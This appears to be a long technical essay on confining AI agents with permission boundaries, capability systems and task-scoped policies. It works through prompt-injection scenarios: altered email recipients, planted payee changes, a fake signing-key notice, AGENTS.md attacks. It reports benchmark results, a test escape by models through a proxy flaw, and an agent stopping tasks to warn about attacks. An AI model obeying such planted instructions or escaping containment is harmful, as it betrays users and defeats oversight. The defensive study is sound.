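On a Mac, a third-party assistant usually runs in the user's own account, but macOS withholds certain data and powers from it until the user grants them. Apple's *Control access to files and folders on Mac* explains how users can choose which applications may open their Desktop, Documents and Downloads folders.

Two permissions grant much broader access. Full Disk Access, as Apple defines it, covers every file on the computer, including data from Mail, Messages and Safari, backups, and some administrative settings for all users. The other began as a permission for assistive technology, such as software that presses buttons for someone who can't use a mouse. An AI agent needs much the same power to operate applications. By macOS 27.2, this permission had become a single setting called "Device Control and Data Access". Apple says an application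 with this permission can send email, monitor the keyboard, record the screen and control any other application, as Hackett (2026) reports in *macOS 27.3 Bringing New Privacy and Full Disk Access Controls*.

In early October 2026, Apple warned that some developers were using Full Disk Access in ways users didn't fully understand, and that more capable and autonomous agents would increase the risks. *Apple is changing Full Disk Access in macOS* (Moren, 2026) reports that Apple promised users would be able to grant this access only through "very explicit user action". The company also noted that access to someone's messages exposes the people they write to, who haven't consented.

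Apple presented Full Disk Access as a provision for backup software. Voorhees (2026) called this nonsense in *Apple Announces Plan to Impose New Full Disk Access Controls*. Only a handful of the applications with the permission on his own MacBook made backups. The others included a file organiser, a news reader, Apple's own image editor and an American football game. He agreed with Apple about agents, but feared that a crackdown would damage many useful programs. His list also shows how freely people had been granting the permission, which gave even a football game access to email it had no obvious use for.

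In the second beta of macOS 27.3, released on 16 November, Apple split the combined setting in two. Accessibility is for assistive technology, and System & App Protection Override is for automation tools. In the latter, the user can choose which applications a tool may control, for example Mail but not Messages. According to Pogorelec's *Apple splits Mac app permissions fearing overreaching AI agents* (2026), users can also make a tool ask each time it needs access, and an indicator appears while one application controls another. Google's Gemini offers a similar choice of applications on the Mac, but the user relies on Google's software to respect it. If macOS enforces the choice, it should hold even when the assistant's software has a bug.

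Full Disk Access became harder to grant. Mac developer Michael Tsai describes the new procedure in *Full Disk Access in macOS 27.3* (2026). The user adds an application by hand and sees a window whose default button is "Choose Folders". To grant full access, the user has to pick "Bypass System Protections", click a separate red button for each type of data, confirm, and enter a password. A red stop sign then stays beside the application in the settings.

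This default is much closer to least privilege than the old switch, but the second beta gave applications no way to tell macOS which folders they needed, so they had to tell the user instead. Apple advised users who didn't know which folders to choose to contact the developer. The third beta, in December, partly fixes this. *Latest macOS 27.3 beta adds a privacy middle ground for AI apps* (Pandey, 2026) reports that a new feature, Private Folders, lets an application request particular sensitive folders instead of the whole disk. *macOS 27.3 Beta 3 Lets You Give Apps Access* (Levytam, 2026) says the prompts also show how many emails or messages the application could reach. Someone who would approve "access to Mail" without much thought may hesitate on seeing that it covers 40,000 emails.

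On 1 December the finished version was still to come, and AppleInsider's *iOS 27.3 public beta 3 is available* (2026) expected it later in the month. Even then, several gaps will probably remain:

- Permissions that users granted earlier stay in force. An agent that received Full Disk Access last year will keep it unless the user goes back and removes it.
- The second beta had no read-only option. Tsai would like one, both as a user and as a developer who doesn't want to request more than he needs. He worries less about reading than some people do, because he blocks most of his applications from the network, so that they can't send out what they read.
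- One permission can partly substitute for another. Tsai's *System & App Protection Override* (2026) notes that the override doesn't seem to include Full Disk Access, but that an application can still get at some of the same data by controlling other applications. An agent that can't open Mail's files can read the messages if it may operate Mail. This is close to Hardy's confused deputy, with Mail in the part of the compiler.

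The permission system also has to work reliably, and Tsai regularly hears from customers for whom it doesn't. Sometimes an application never appears in the list where the user should approve it. Some of the fixes involve switching off System Integrity Protection, which normally stops even administrators from changing core parts of macOS, and users shouldn't have to learn to do that just to approve a mail filter.

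Apple has also strengthened the boundaries that don't depend on prompts. Tsai's *Golden Gate Application Support Protection* quotes a report that macOS 27 moved its record of privacy permissions to a place where even a program with Full Disk Access can't alter it. Before that change, a hijacked agent with Full Disk Access might have been able to grant itself other permissions. macOS 27 also restricts access to the data folders of some hand-picked applications outside Apple's sandbox, including Firefox.

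Some people who run agents think Apple has gone in the wrong direction. The developer Peter Steinberger, whom Tsai quotes, wanted fewer alerts so that agents could work without "constant babysitting". He complained that he couldn't leave an agent to build iPhone applications even on a Mac with no private data on it. His complaint is reasonable for that machine, where the boundary protects almost nothing, but the same alerts would be easier to justify on a Mac with ten years of family email.

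### Applications that declare what an assistant may do

Permission to control Mail covers everything a person could do there with a mouse and keyboard. Mail's developers could instead declare a list of actions that an assistant may call, each with named inputs of a fixed type. "Send message", for instance, might take a list of addresses, some text and an attachment. An assistant with only this action could not search the mailbox or set up automatic forwarding.

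Declared actions, which are tool calls that an application offers to the operating system's assistant, are easier to check than clicks. When an assistant clicks on the screen, the operating system can't easily tell whether the click will send a message or close a window. A declared action comes with its name and inputs, so ordinary software can require confirmation for "send" and allow "count unread messages" without it.

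Apple's version, App Intents, dates from 2022 and also supplies actions to the Shortcuts automation program. According to MacRumors' *Third iOS 27.3 and macOS Golden Gate 27.3 Public Betas Now Available* (2026), the iOS 27.3 beta extends what Siri can do across Apple's own applications and lets other developers create actions for Siri to carry out. A developer can make an intent require an unlocked device or pause for the user's confirmation.

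It is less clear how much of this Apple will standardise. *Confirmation, permissions, and reversibility for agentic actions*, a question on Apple's developer site, asks whether an intent can declare how risky it is in a way that the system respects, and how to stop the model from carrying out irreversible actions on its own. If every developer has to design their own confirmation, a user's protection will depend on the least carefully designed application that Siri can call.

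Android's equivalent, AppFunctions, arrived with Android 16 in 2025. An application publishes functions with a description of what each does and which inputs it needs, and another program needs a dedicated permission to call them. That permission controls which assistants may use AppFunctions, but the application or the assistant has to provide any check on a particular action, such as a confirmation before a payment.

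The corresponding components on Windows are tool servers, which Microsoft calls agent connectors. They use the Model Context Protocol, a common format for describing tools to a model and passing its requests to them. A developer registers the server in a central registry on the PC, where agents can find it. According to Microsoft's December 2025 description, registered servers run inside the agent workspace by default, so a faulty or malicious server has the same file limits as the agent. Windows also requires the user's consent before an agent can run these servers, and the user can enable the ones each agent needs on that agent's settings page. Microsoft describes no general check on the values that an agent passes to a server once the user has agreed.

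Declared actions cover only what developers thought to declare. In Deutscher's example, a designer wants a sketch turned into an animation, which would require an animation program with suitable actions. Most programs have menus long before they have anything like App Intents, so assistants will still do much of their work through the screen, which requires broader permissions.

### The errand for Bob inside a boundary

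Suppose the assistant has its own Windows account. The user has allowed it to use the six folders, and the meeting notes and Bob's document are both in Documents. The user keeps the salary spreadsheet in a folder outside the six. The assistant can send mail through a declared action and has no other access to the mailbox. The attacker has edited the notes, and could try several things:

- The attacker replaces the document's name with that of the salary spreadsheet. The assistant asks for the spreadsheet and gets an error. If the user had kept it in Documents, Bob would have received it.
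- The attacker adds an instruction to search for password-reset messages and forward them. The assistant has no action that searches mail, so it can't comply. An assistant with permission to operate the whole mail program could.
- The attacker adds an instruction to run a malicious program. The program can damage files in the six folders, but it can't read the user's saved passwords or change Windows itself.
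- The attacker replaces Bob's address. The assistant sends the document to the attacker.

In the last case every check passes. Windows lets the assistant open the notes and the document because the user shared both. The mail action accepts the address because it is valid. A rule about network connections doesn't help, because the assistant contacts the same mail server whoever the recipient is.

Stricter settings of the same kind would not fix this. A typical access rule depends only on the account making the request, the resource requested and the action to be performed. The email to Bob and the email to the attacker both involve the agent's account, the mail service and the action "send", so such a rule must allow both or refuse both, and refusing both means giving up the errand. Sharing fewer files would not help either, since an assistant that can open only the notes and the right document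 can still send that document to the wrong person.

A rule could distinguish the two emails if it also checked the recipient, for example by allowing mail only to people in the user's contacts. This would block the attacker's email, but it would also block the legitimate one if Bob is not in the contacts, which is quite likely because the user had to point the assistant to the notes for his address. A better rule would need to account for where the address came from and whether that source should be trusted to supply a recipient, which accounts and folder permissions don't record.

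Local boundaries are also limited because much of what people want to protect isn't on their computer. A new Windows account ordinarily starts without the user's browser logins. But to send mail from the user's address, the assistant needs access to the user's mail account. If the user simply signs in for it, the assistant can reach everything in that account, whatever the folder permissions on the PC. EchoLeak involved mail and documents that Copilot could search through Microsoft's online services, so a separate account on the victim's PC would have made no difference.

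Containment is usually defended as one layer of several, and Microsoft treats it that way. Microsoft says that Copilot Actions may request further approval before sensitive steps and that its Defender security software looks for prompt injection as it happens. The expected loss from an attack is roughly the chance that it takes over the assistant, multiplied by the value of what the assistant can then reach. Training and detectors reduce the chance of a takeover, while boundaries reduce the value within reach. Anthropic's improved browser safeguards cut the attack success rate against Claude Opus 4.5 by a factor of nearly six. If an account boundary also put nine-tenths of the value out of reach, the two together would cut the expected loss by a factor of more than fifty. The true benefit would probably be smaller, because attackers will concentrate on whatever remains within reach.

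That reply is persuasive for the mailbox search and the stolen passwords, where the boundary blocks access to most of what the attacker wanted, but it is weaker for the false address. An attacker who changes both the address and the document's name can make the assistant email out any file in the shared folders, and Windows will treat each email as normal assistant activity.

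## Giving the assistant only the capabilities it needs

A separate account gives an assistant the same access for every task, whether the user wants it to send one document or count tomorrow's appointments. In a capability design, each agent starts with no access and receives references only to the things its task requires, so it cannot act on anything else.

An attacker cannot get an assistant to delete files if it has no capability to delete them. A model that has learned to refuse suspicious requests still decides each time whether to refuse, and an attacker can try to influence that decision. Under ambient authority, which Miller and colleagues compare to a world of doors that open by themselves for the right person, a stranger's email can lead the assistant to take any action the user could take.

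A language model produces text and can't hold a reference, so the software around it has to connect its words to a capability. Of the three main systems here, one does this in the operating system's kernel, one in the program that runs the agent, and one in the compiler for a programming language.

### A compartment for every agent and tool

Alhindi (2026), in *Taming AI Agents with seL4*, puts an agent's limits in the kernel. The OpenAI models that escaped from a test in July 2026 did so through a flaw in a package proxy, software that was supposed to be their only way to reach the outside. Alhindi wants the code that limits an agent to be small enough to verify. seL4 is a microkernel, a kernel that does only a few essential jobs, and has about 10,000 lines of code. Researchers have proved, with a computer checking the proof, that the code matches its specification. They have also proved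 that, in certain configurations, a program can read and change only what its capabilities allow. The proofs assume that the hardware works correctly and don't cover leaks through timing.

Alhindi's main example is a team of agents that pays the bills of a small firm. A coordinator talks to the user. An email agent reads messages from suppliers, an invoice agent checks invoices against the firm's records, an approval agent approves payments, and a payment agent makes them. Every agent runs in its own protection domain, a compartment with its own memory and its own capabilities, and so does every tool, such as the inbox or the bank. A tool call then works like this:

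1. The agent's model chooses a function, such as "approve payment".
2. The agent's software makes a call on the channel for that function. Each channel leads to one function of one tool, and using it requires a capability, which the kernel keeps in memory that no program can alter.
3. The kernel checks whether the agent's compartment holds that capability. If it doesn't, the kernel refuses the call and the tool never runs.
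4. If it does, the kernel passes the call to the tool along with a badge, a number that identifies the caller and that the caller can't change.
5. The tool does the work and replies.

The email agent's only channel leads to the inbox, so a payment demand in an email can't make it pay anyone. Each of the bank's four functions has its own channel, and the approval agent can approve a payment but not make one. The badge prevents a hijacked agent from approving payments in the approval agent's name, because the bank records the caller that the kernel identifies and ignores any name in the request.

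Agents hand work to each other through shared memory. Each pair allowed to work together has two regions, and each agent can write to only one of them. If an agent tries to write anywhere else, the kernel stops that agent and the others keep running.

### What the kernel stopped

To measure the protection, Alhindi ran the banking and Slack parts of AgentDojo, which contain 37 user tasks and 249 attack cases, three times each with OpenAI's gpt-4o-mini. The simulated bank and chat service ran on an ordinary computer, while the agent ran in an seL4 compartment with a separate channel for each function. The agent held every channel in one configuration and only the channels its task needed in the other. The model received the full list of functions in both, so the configurations differed only in the agent's capabilities.

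| Measure | Every function | Only the task's functions |
|---|---|---|
| Attacks that succeeded by fooling the model | 48% | 7% |
| Attacks that succeeded when the attacker controlled the agent's code | 248 of 249 | 67 of those 248 |
| Tasks completed without an attack | 68% | 58% |
| Tasks completed under attack | 46% | 43% |

Attacks succeeded 52% of the time in ordinary AgentDojo, and moving the agent into seL4 changed that little by itself. Limiting the agent's capabilities accounted for most of the reduction in successful attacks. The kernel refused all 2,095 calls that the fooled model made to functions it didn't hold. But refusals directly stopped only 233 of the 358 attacks that had succeeded with every function available. Another 90 failed even though the kernel had refused none of the functions they needed, in some cases because the model happened not to follow the planted instruction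 that time.

In the test with the attacker in control, a script took the model's place and made every call the attack required. The kernel blocked 181 of 248 attacks, or 73%. This is probably the better guide to how much the capabilities protect, because it doesn't depend on how easily gpt-4o-mini is fooled or how competently it carries out an attack. The other 27% needed only functions that the user's own task also needed. A more capable model, once fooled, could come closer to 27% than to 7%.

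Alhindi reports that the fall from 68% to 58% of tasks completed was not statistically significant (p = 0.267). If the limits made no difference, chance would still produce a gap at least this large about a quarter of the time. This result is only weak evidence that the limits did not reduce task completion. With only 37 tasks, ten percentage points is about four tasks, and a test this small could easily miss a real loss. A real loss is also plausible because the model sometimes tried to use a function it could see but not use.

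The permissions were a best case because Alhindi took them from AgentDojo's reference solutions, so each agent got exactly the functions used in a correct answer to its task. Someone granting permissions before knowing the task would probably grant more, and more attacks would get through. The model is also small and old, and other models may follow planted text more or less often. Alhindi ran the system as a debug build on an emulated processor, which the proofs about seL4 don't cover, and did not measure its speed.

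### A permission to pay that doesn't name the payee

Every attack that succeeded against the limited agent used only functions that the task needed. About half used "send money", which the agent had so it could pay a bill, to pay the attacker instead. A capability for that function does not restrict who receives the money.

The errand for Bob has the same weakness. The assistant needs a capability to send email, so the kernel lets it send the document to the attacker's address. Capabilities do stop the mailbox search, because the errand doesn't require one. They stop the attacker from substituting the salary spreadsheet for Bob's document only if the assistant's capability covers that document alone, but the document's name is in the notes that the attacker has edited.

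A capability to send mail only to Bob would prevent mail from going to the false address, but someone would have to create that capability without relying on the notes. Alhindi suggests adding rules that limit the values in each call or where data may flow, and placing those rules in a trusted compartment that no agent can bypass.

Popular software for building agents has the same gap. *Capability Gates Are Not Authorization* (Mellafe Zuvic, 2026) found that LangChain, LangGraph, LlamaIndex, and a toolkit from the payments company Stripe can all limit which tools an agent gets, but by default don't check whether the agent may use a particular value, such as a payee's account.

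### Checking a whole team before it runs

Dividing work among several agents limits each one's capabilities, but the agents still pass text to each other. In the accounts-payable team, a sentence from a supplier's email can travel through the email agent and the invoice agent to the coordinator, which can change the bank's list of payees. Parisel warned about such combinations in theory. Alhindi looks for them before the system starts, in the files that specify what the kernel will enforce.

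The check applies Meta's Rule of Two to the team as a whole. It labels a function U if it returns untrusted text, P if it returns private data, and C if it changes something or sends something out. It then draws an arrow from one agent to another wherever the first can write to memory, or to a tool, that the second reads. Let F(a) be the set of functions that agent *a* can call, R(U) the agents that untrusted text can reach by following the arrows, and R(P) the agents that private data can reach. The team is unsafe if

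∃ a ∈ R(U) ∩ R(P) such that F(a) contains a function labelled C.

At least one agent can act and can receive both untrusted text and private data. It doesn't matter which agent read the email or which one opened the private records.

Each of the five agents obeys the Rule of Two on its own, but in the team every agent except the email agent breaks it. The approval and payment agents have no direct link to the email agent, but they read a shared ledger in which the invoice agent writes notes. A reviewer could easily overlook this route, because a ledger of who did what looks like a safety feature.

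Alhindi then tested whether an attack could use such a route. An email from a supplier's usual address contained a genuine invoice, a new bank account number, and instructions for any AI assistant to update the account before the firm approved the invoice. The instructions reached the coordinator in 23 of 40 runs, and in 7 of those the coordinator changed the supplier's account. In one run it also replaced the accounts of two other suppliers. The firm lost no money during the test because each invoice had already been approved with the old account, but the next payment would have gone to the new one.

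The fix was to replace the email agent with a parser, a small program with no model in it. The parser returns only the invoice number, the order number, the total and the supplier's name. In 40 more runs no part of the note reached any agent, and no account changed. The parser would presumably also ignore a real supplier's new bank details, so a person would have to enter those.

This solution suits a team that needs a few fixed fields from each email, but an assistant that summarises a landlord's letter has to read the letter. For such cases, Alhindi suggests removing either private data or the power to act from the agents that the text can reach, or cutting the links that carry the text to them.

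The check also depends on a team whose members and links never change after the system starts. This may be reasonable for an accounts office, but an operating-system assistant gets a different task every few minutes. Programs on seL4 can create and revoke capabilities while running, but then nobody could read the whole policy in advance, and the analysis would have to account for each change.

### Separate permissions for each coding agent

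Ordinary software can also keep separate capabilities for each agent, without a special kernel. *Authority Is Not a String* (Bouras, Dai and Mechtaev, 2026) presents CapScope, a system for coding agents, which read files, edit them and run commands. CapScope is part of the harness, the program that runs the agent's loop and carries out its tool calls.

A capability in CapScope combines a type of action (read, write or execute) with a limit on where it applies. One capability might permit writing to any file in the folder "src", and another might permit commands that begin with "pytest", a program for running tests. The harness keeps a separate list for each agent, outside the text that the model reads, and uses the lists as follows:

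1. Before any agent reads a file, a separate model sees the user's request and the names of the project's files, but not their contents. It predicts which permissions the task will need. Ordinary code checks the prediction and fixes it as the maximum for the session.
2. When the main agent gives part of the work to another agent, it asks for permissions on that agent's behalf. The harness drops anything beyond the maximum.
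3. Before each tool call, the harness works out which file the call really refers to, or splits a compound command into its parts, and looks for a matching capability in the calling agent's list. If it finds none, it blocks the call.

The model still refers to files by name, and the harness accepts or rejects each name. Bouras and colleagues therefore describe CapScope as a reference monitor, a checkpoint that every request must pass, rather than a capability system of Hardy's kind.

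An example from CapScope shows why each agent needs its own list of permissions. A developer asks for a fix to some failing login tests. An agent called the runner runs the tests, and another called the patcher edits the code. An attacker has planted an official-looking notice in the test output that a signing key has changed, with a new key to paste into a source file. The attacker knows the new key and could use it to forge logins. A list of forbidden files would be unlikely to include that file, because it is an ordinary part of the project. A single set of permissions for the whole task would have to allow the edit, because the repair itself requires editing source files. Under CapScope, only the patcher can edit source files, so the runner, which read the notice, cannot insert the key.

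Bouras and colleagues tested CapScope on five small Python repairs. They planted instructions in five kinds of places and ran each combination of repair and place three times. They compared CapScope with three other arrangements that used the same model, qwen3.5-flash, and the same division of work.

| Permissions | Runs in which the attack took effect | Repairs completed | Mean time |
|---|---|---|---|
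| No restrictions | 47 of 75 | 72 of 75 | 145 seconds |
| Fixed list of forbidden actions | 46 of 75 | 70 of 75 | 140 seconds |
| One set of permissions for the task | 33 of 75 | 68 of 75 | 194 seconds |
| CapScope, a set for each agent | 3 of 75 | 68 of 75 | 316 seconds |

The fixed list barely helped, because the planted instructions were for actions a developer might reasonably take in another task. Tailoring permissions to the task helped somewhat, but most of the improvement appeared only when each agent had its own permissions. Per-agent permissions required no more repairs than the single task-wide set, although runs took much longer. The model often kept trying after a refusal, and five runs reached the 15-minute limit.

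CapScope's seven failed repairs show what can go wrong with narrow permissions. In two, the first step did not predict that the task would require editing source code. In two others, the runner found the correct fix but had no permission to make it, and nothing passed the fix on to the patcher. The remaining three passed their tests but ran out of time.

All three successful attacks came through AGENTS.md, an instruction file that coding agents load automatically. Bouras and colleagues trace such attacks to two causes. An agent may receive broader permissions than its part of the work requires, or the planted text may influence how the main agent describes that work, so that the harness grants the permissions the attacker wants. The session's limit on permissions still applies, but it doesn't stop an attack that needs only permissions the task also needs.

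The test covers only one model and five tasks, so it is weak evidence about real projects. CapScope also needs a sandbox, because an agent allowed to run "pytest" can run any code in the project, and search commands can read files the agent isn't allowed to read.

Permissions should also end when the work that required them does. In *Lingering Authority*, Santos-Grueiro (2026) tested a system that withdraws a coding agent's capability at the end of the subtask it was for. The system rejected all ten later attempts to reuse a capability, while a version with the same grants but no withdrawal allowed all ten. *AGENTCAP* (2026) also gives each capability a lifetime and a budget, and binds it to one agent and session. By contrast, Gemini's "Always allow" setting carries permissions over to later tasks.

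### Letting a compiler check the agent's program

CapScope checks each action separately, so it can't stop an agent from reading a secret with one permitted call and sending it away with another. *Tracking Capabilities for Safer Agents* (Odersky, Zhao and colleagues, 2026) addresses this by having the agent write a short program for each step instead of making separate tool calls. A compiler checks the whole program before any of it runs.

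The programs are in Scala 3, a language in which every value has a type, such as "number" or "text". An experimental feature extends a value's type with a list of the capabilities the value can use. For example, the type of a function that writes to the file "summary" includes that file. A function whose capability list is empty is called pure. It can calculate a result from its input, but it can't write a file, contact a website or print anything.

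Secret files arrive in a wrapper called Classified. The agent's program can apply a function to the contents only if the function is pure, and the result is also wrapped. For example, the program can count the words in a secret contract, but if the counting function also saves the text somewhere else, it is no longer pure and the compiler rejects the program. When the program prints a wrapped value, the user sees the contents, while the agent's model receives only "Classified(\*\*\*\*)". For work that requires understanding the text, such as summarizing it, the program can pass the wrapped text to a second model on the user's machine and get a wrapped summary back.

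The compiler also limits how long access lasts. A program receives access to a folder for one block of code, and the compiler rejects any attempt to keep that access after the block ends.

Odersky and colleagues tested this on a software project with a folder of secrets. They combined 12 ordinary tasks with 10 planted attacks, and added 11 requests in which the user directly asked for secrets or impersonated someone entitled to them. With the wrapper, neither Claude Sonnet 4.6 nor MiniMax M2.5 revealed a secret in any of its 131 trials. Without it, Sonnet revealed secrets in 2 trials and MiniMax in 11. The wrapper didn't make the agents less useful. Sonnet completed 99% of the ordinary tasks with it and 83% without it, and MiniMax completed 90% with it and 88% without it. Odersky and colleagues think Sonnet's low score without the wrapper may come from the test's time limits and from its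 habit of stopping to warn the user about an attack.

They also ran all four parts of AgentDojo with two models. Only one of 1,926 attack trials counted as a success, and that one was doubtful. The agent booked the hotel the user wanted, but the trial was scored as a success because the agent quoted reviews that mentioned the attacker's hotel, and AgentDojo's scoring checks for that name.

The effect on ordinary work is less clear. Odersky and colleagues describe their system's task completion rate as comparable to that of CaMeL, the Google DeepMind system whose "capabilities" are really data tags. This is roughly true of the banking tasks. In the office workspace, which most resembles an operating-system assistant's job, their system completed 53% of tasks with o4-mini-high, while CaMeL completed 81%. With Gemini 2.5 Pro, the two were close on the workspace tasks, and their system completed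 64% of the travel tasks while CaMeL completed 1%. On customer-service tasks with no attacker, three models did slightly better writing Scala than making ordinary tool calls, but MiniMax did slightly worse with Scala on a set of software repairs.

In the errand for Bob, if the user has marked the document as secret, the wrapper stops the program from putting the text into an email to either the attacker or Bob. Sending it to Bob would require a special function for secret documents, and that function would need a way to tell Bob's address from the attacker's. If the document isn't marked, the compiler may accept a program that sends it to the wrong address.

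The guarantee also has gaps that Odersky and colleagues acknowledge. A program could leak information through how long it takes to run, and the compiler cannot check any outside command the program starts. The researchers recommend adding a short list of permitted commands and a sandbox.

### How hard developers find capabilities

Capabilities have existed since the 1960s, but few mainstream systems use them fully. Hardy's team had feared that capabilities would take up most of the computer's storage, but their systems were usually smaller than equivalent ones with access lists, because capabilities replaced many other mechanisms. Hardy also warned that systems that added capabilities to their existing protections sometimes got the disadvantages of both.

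Recent studies of CHERI, a processor design that builds capabilities into hardware, suggest that learning to use capabilities is a real obstacle. C programs track data with pointers, which are essentially memory addresses. CHERI replaces each pointer with a capability that also records how much memory the program may use there and what it may do with it. In *Not quite a piece of CHERI-cake*, Alhindi and Hallett (2025) asked nine C programmers who were new to CHERI to adapt an 89-line program, which required changing the types of five variables.

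All nine participants had read the introductory guides and could explain what a capability was. They all dealt with the compiler's first warning, but only six dealt with the second; the other three gave up. Several understood the cause of a problem but made changes almost at random, which Alhindi and Hallett call "floundering". "I'm charging around just hoping to change things!" one of them said. Five were confident that the program would run despite the warnings, but it would crash. The study was small and took place in a laboratory. Participants explained capabilities better afterwards, so practice may help.

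*Biting the CHERI bullet* (Faily, 2025), a longer study, found similar problems among professionals. It followed 15 teams from companies and universities that spent up to 12 months moving defence-related software to CHERI. Almost every team had trouble with the documentation, and many struggled to find clear guidance on dividing a program into compartments, which is the part most relevant to agents. The code changes were often tiny, but finding the lines to change could take a long time. One team moved a library of about 217,000 lines by changing 39 lines and adding 10 to its build tools.

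seL4 asks more of developers than CHERI does. Most existing agent software can't run in its compartments, and Alhindi considers writing the system description by hand tedious and prone to error. Alhindi's solution is a generator that produces the description from a short file listing each agent's tools and the agents it may hand work to.

Models may be able to take over some of this work. In the customer-service tests, at most 8% of the Scala programs that models wrote needed another attempt, and the models usually fixed these in one or two tries using the compiler's error messages. But people had already set the limits those models worked within. Odersky and colleagues needed about 1,000 lines of Scala for the shared library, and a person still has to decide which files are secret and which folders and websites each task may use.

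## Deriving permissions from each request

In Alhindi's tests, each agent received exactly the functions that AgentDojo's reference solution used. An assistant on someone's laptop has no reference solution, so its permissions have to be worked out from the user's request. Supporters of task-scoped permissions want this done at the start of every task, before the assistant has read anything an attacker could have written. The permissions lapse when the task ends.

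*Towards Elastic Least Privilege for Agent Planning* (Parkinson, Wang and Mustafa, 2026) mainly argues that the right permissions change with each request, as in the GitLab example, so a fixed set has to be broad enough for every request. In its example from GitHub, a code-hosting service, one common type of access token lets a coding assistant use about 40 tools, 16 of which can change things, in every project its user can access. Summarising the open issues in one project takes two read-only tools.

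### From a request to a policy

The most thoroughly tested design of this kind is Progent. Shi, He and colleagues (2025), in *Progent*, have a language model write a list of rules for each task. Each rule allows or forbids one tool, and can limit the values that the assistant passes to it. The system works like this:

1. The policy model reads the user's request and the descriptions of the available tools, then writes the first policy. At this stage it has seen no mail, files or web pages.
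2. The assistant proposes a tool call. Ordinary software compares the tool's name and values with the rules, starting with the "forbid" rules. If no rule matches, the software blocks the call and explains why, so that the assistant can try something else.
3. After a call has run, the policy model decides whether the result might change what the task requires. It decides this without seeing the result, so text planted there can't influence the decision.
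4. If a change might be necessary, the model reads the result and proposes a new policy.
5. A solver, which is a program that settles logical questions, compares the two policies. A new policy that only removes permissions takes effect at once. If it adds any, it needs approval.

For the last step, let A(P) be the set of all tool calls that policy P allows. A new policy P′ takes effect automatically only if

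A(P′) ⊆ A(P)

The solver looks for a call that the proposed policy P′ allows and the current policy P does not. If it finds one, the change is an expansion and needs approval. Replacing one permitted recipient with another therefore needs approval, even though the number of recipients stays the same. Between approvals, the assistant's permissions can shrink but not expand, even if an attacker controls the policy model's output.

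Some tasks require expanding the policy. In Shi and colleagues' example, a user asks the assistant to do whatever is on the to-do list that Alice emailed. The first policy allows only a search for that email. The task on the list is to summarize recent mail and post the summary on Slack, so the assistant needs more tools. One of the recent emails contains an instruction to forward the whole inbox to a stranger, which would require another new permission. The solver flags both changes but can't determine which the user would want.

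On AgentDojo, with GPT-4o as both the assistant and the policy model, Progent cut the attack success rate from 39.9% to 1.0%. On Agent Security Bench (ASB), another test of prompt injection, the rate fell from 70.3% to 3.9%. Shi and colleagues report that Progent preserved utility on both. They left out two AgentDojo attacks that steer the assistant towards a particular hotel, because Progent isn't designed to stop an attacker from influencing a choice among permitted options. It also doesn't stop a planted instruction that only changes what the assistant tells the user.

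These results are weaker evidence for the solver than they might seem, because the main tests approved every expansion automatically to imitate a careless user. The 1.0% attack success rate therefore depended on the policy model's own resistance to planted text. That resistance was fairly good, since planted instructions to permit more tools raised the rate only slightly. Keeping the first policy unchanged throughout the task gave a rate of 2.5%, and refusing all expansions gave the lowest rate of any automatic setting. No attack succeeded when a person reviewed the policies, but Shi and colleagues assumed a security-conscious reviewer who would reject a malicious address. Only 6% of policy updates were expansions, so such a reviewer would not have had much to review.

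The AgentDojo runs also included a fixed rule that let the assistant use non-sensitive, read-only tools in every task, so they provide little evidence about whether a model can limit what an assistant reads.

### A policy for the errand

Suppose the user had given Bob's address and the document's name in the request. A policy in Progent's style might then be:

```
allow read_file   when path == "Meetings/Last meeting"
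allow read_file   when path == "Documents/Project plan"
allow send_email  when to == ["bob@example.com"]
                  and attachments == ["Documents/Project plan"]
```

The software blocks everything else. A planted instruction to search for password-reset messages fails because no rule allows a mailbox search. The assistant cannot open or attach the salary spreadsheet. If the attacker has changed Bob's address in the notes, the email also fails, because the last rule allows only his real address.

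In the actual request, both details are missing and have to come from the notes. The policy model could deal with the missing address in several ways:

- It could have ordinary software look Bob up in the user's address book before the assistant opens the notes. The attacker's address would then fail, but this works only if Bob is in the address book.
- It could allow only reading the notes at first, then propose a rule for the address it finds there. That is an expansion, so the user would see the address before approving it, and might or might not notice that it was wrong.
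- It could allow mail to anyone at first, then restrict it to the address in the notes. This only removes permissions, so it would take effect without approval. If the attacker had changed the address, the attacker would become the only person the assistant could write to.

The last possibility is a weakness in treating every restriction as safe. In Shi and colleagues' Slack example, the policy similarly allows messages to anyone until a tool returns the user's Slack name, then allows messages only to that name. This works well when the tool is reliable, but the solver checks only that the new policy is narrower, not whether the remaining recipient is the right one.

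Progent also accepts fixed rules that apply to every task, and a policy written for one task can't allow anything these rules forbid. A company could use a fixed rule to stop assistants from emailing documents to outside addresses.

### The smallest set of account permissions

Progent uses a model to determine which permissions are necessary. *MiniScope* (Zhu, Tseng and colleagues, 2025) uses a solver instead and asks the user to approve the result. It works with OAuth, the standard that lets someone connect an application to an online account without sharing the password. OAuth divides access into scopes, which are named bundles of functions such as "read calendar events".

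MiniScope starts each assistant with no permissions. The assistant submits a plan listing the functions it wants to call, and the solver chooses scopes that cover the plan at the lowest total cost:

minimise Σ cost(v) · x(v)

Here x(v) is 1 if the solver chooses scope v and 0 if it doesn't, and each planned call must have at least one chosen scope that permits it. The penalty for choosing a scope is the number of functions it permits. The user can then refuse the chosen scopes or allow them once, for the session, or always. MiniScope holds the account credentials without sharing them and checks every call before passing it on.

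A solver is useful because scopes overlap in confusing ways. In Google Calendar, more than one scope can authorise 24 of the 37 functions, and the scope names can be misleading. Zhu and colleagues asked language models to choose scopes for the same plans. GPT-5, Claude Sonnet 4.5 and Gemini 2.5 Flash made the best choice 70% to 83% of the time, and two open-weight models did so 20% to 34% of the time. People have also made mistakes in shipped products. ChatGPT's Gmail connector requested scopes covering 50 functions when 32 would have been enough. The extra functions included changing and deleting email, although the connector offered only reading.

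Counting functions is a crude measure of danger, since one function that deletes a mailbox can do more harm than five that read its settings. Zhu and colleagues say developers can substitute another measure. But there may be no single least set of permissions. For example, one option might let an assistant read everything in one folder, and another might let it read the subject line of every email. Neither contains the other, and users could reasonably disagree about which is more intrusive. *Incomparable Minima in Agent Tool Authorization* (2026) notes that the MiniScope paper doesn't discuss whether the solver's answer is unique.

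The assistant writes MiniScope's plan and may already have read planted text, so MiniScope's protection depends on the user noticing an odd request. In one example, a user asks the assistant to reply to a film night invitation, and the invitation tells the assistant to delete the email afterwards. The new plan requires full access to Gmail. The user refuses, which prevents the deletion but also stops the task before the reply is sent.

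Zhu and colleagues did not measure how often attacks succeeded. They acknowledge that MiniScope can't stop an attack that stays within a scope the user has granted, such as sending the right document to the wrong person. They chose broad bundles because users who have to approve every recipient may stop reading the prompts. Even so, simulated Gmail users had to confirm something for 18% to 60% of requests, depending on how cautious they were.

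### Temporary permissions for phones and planners

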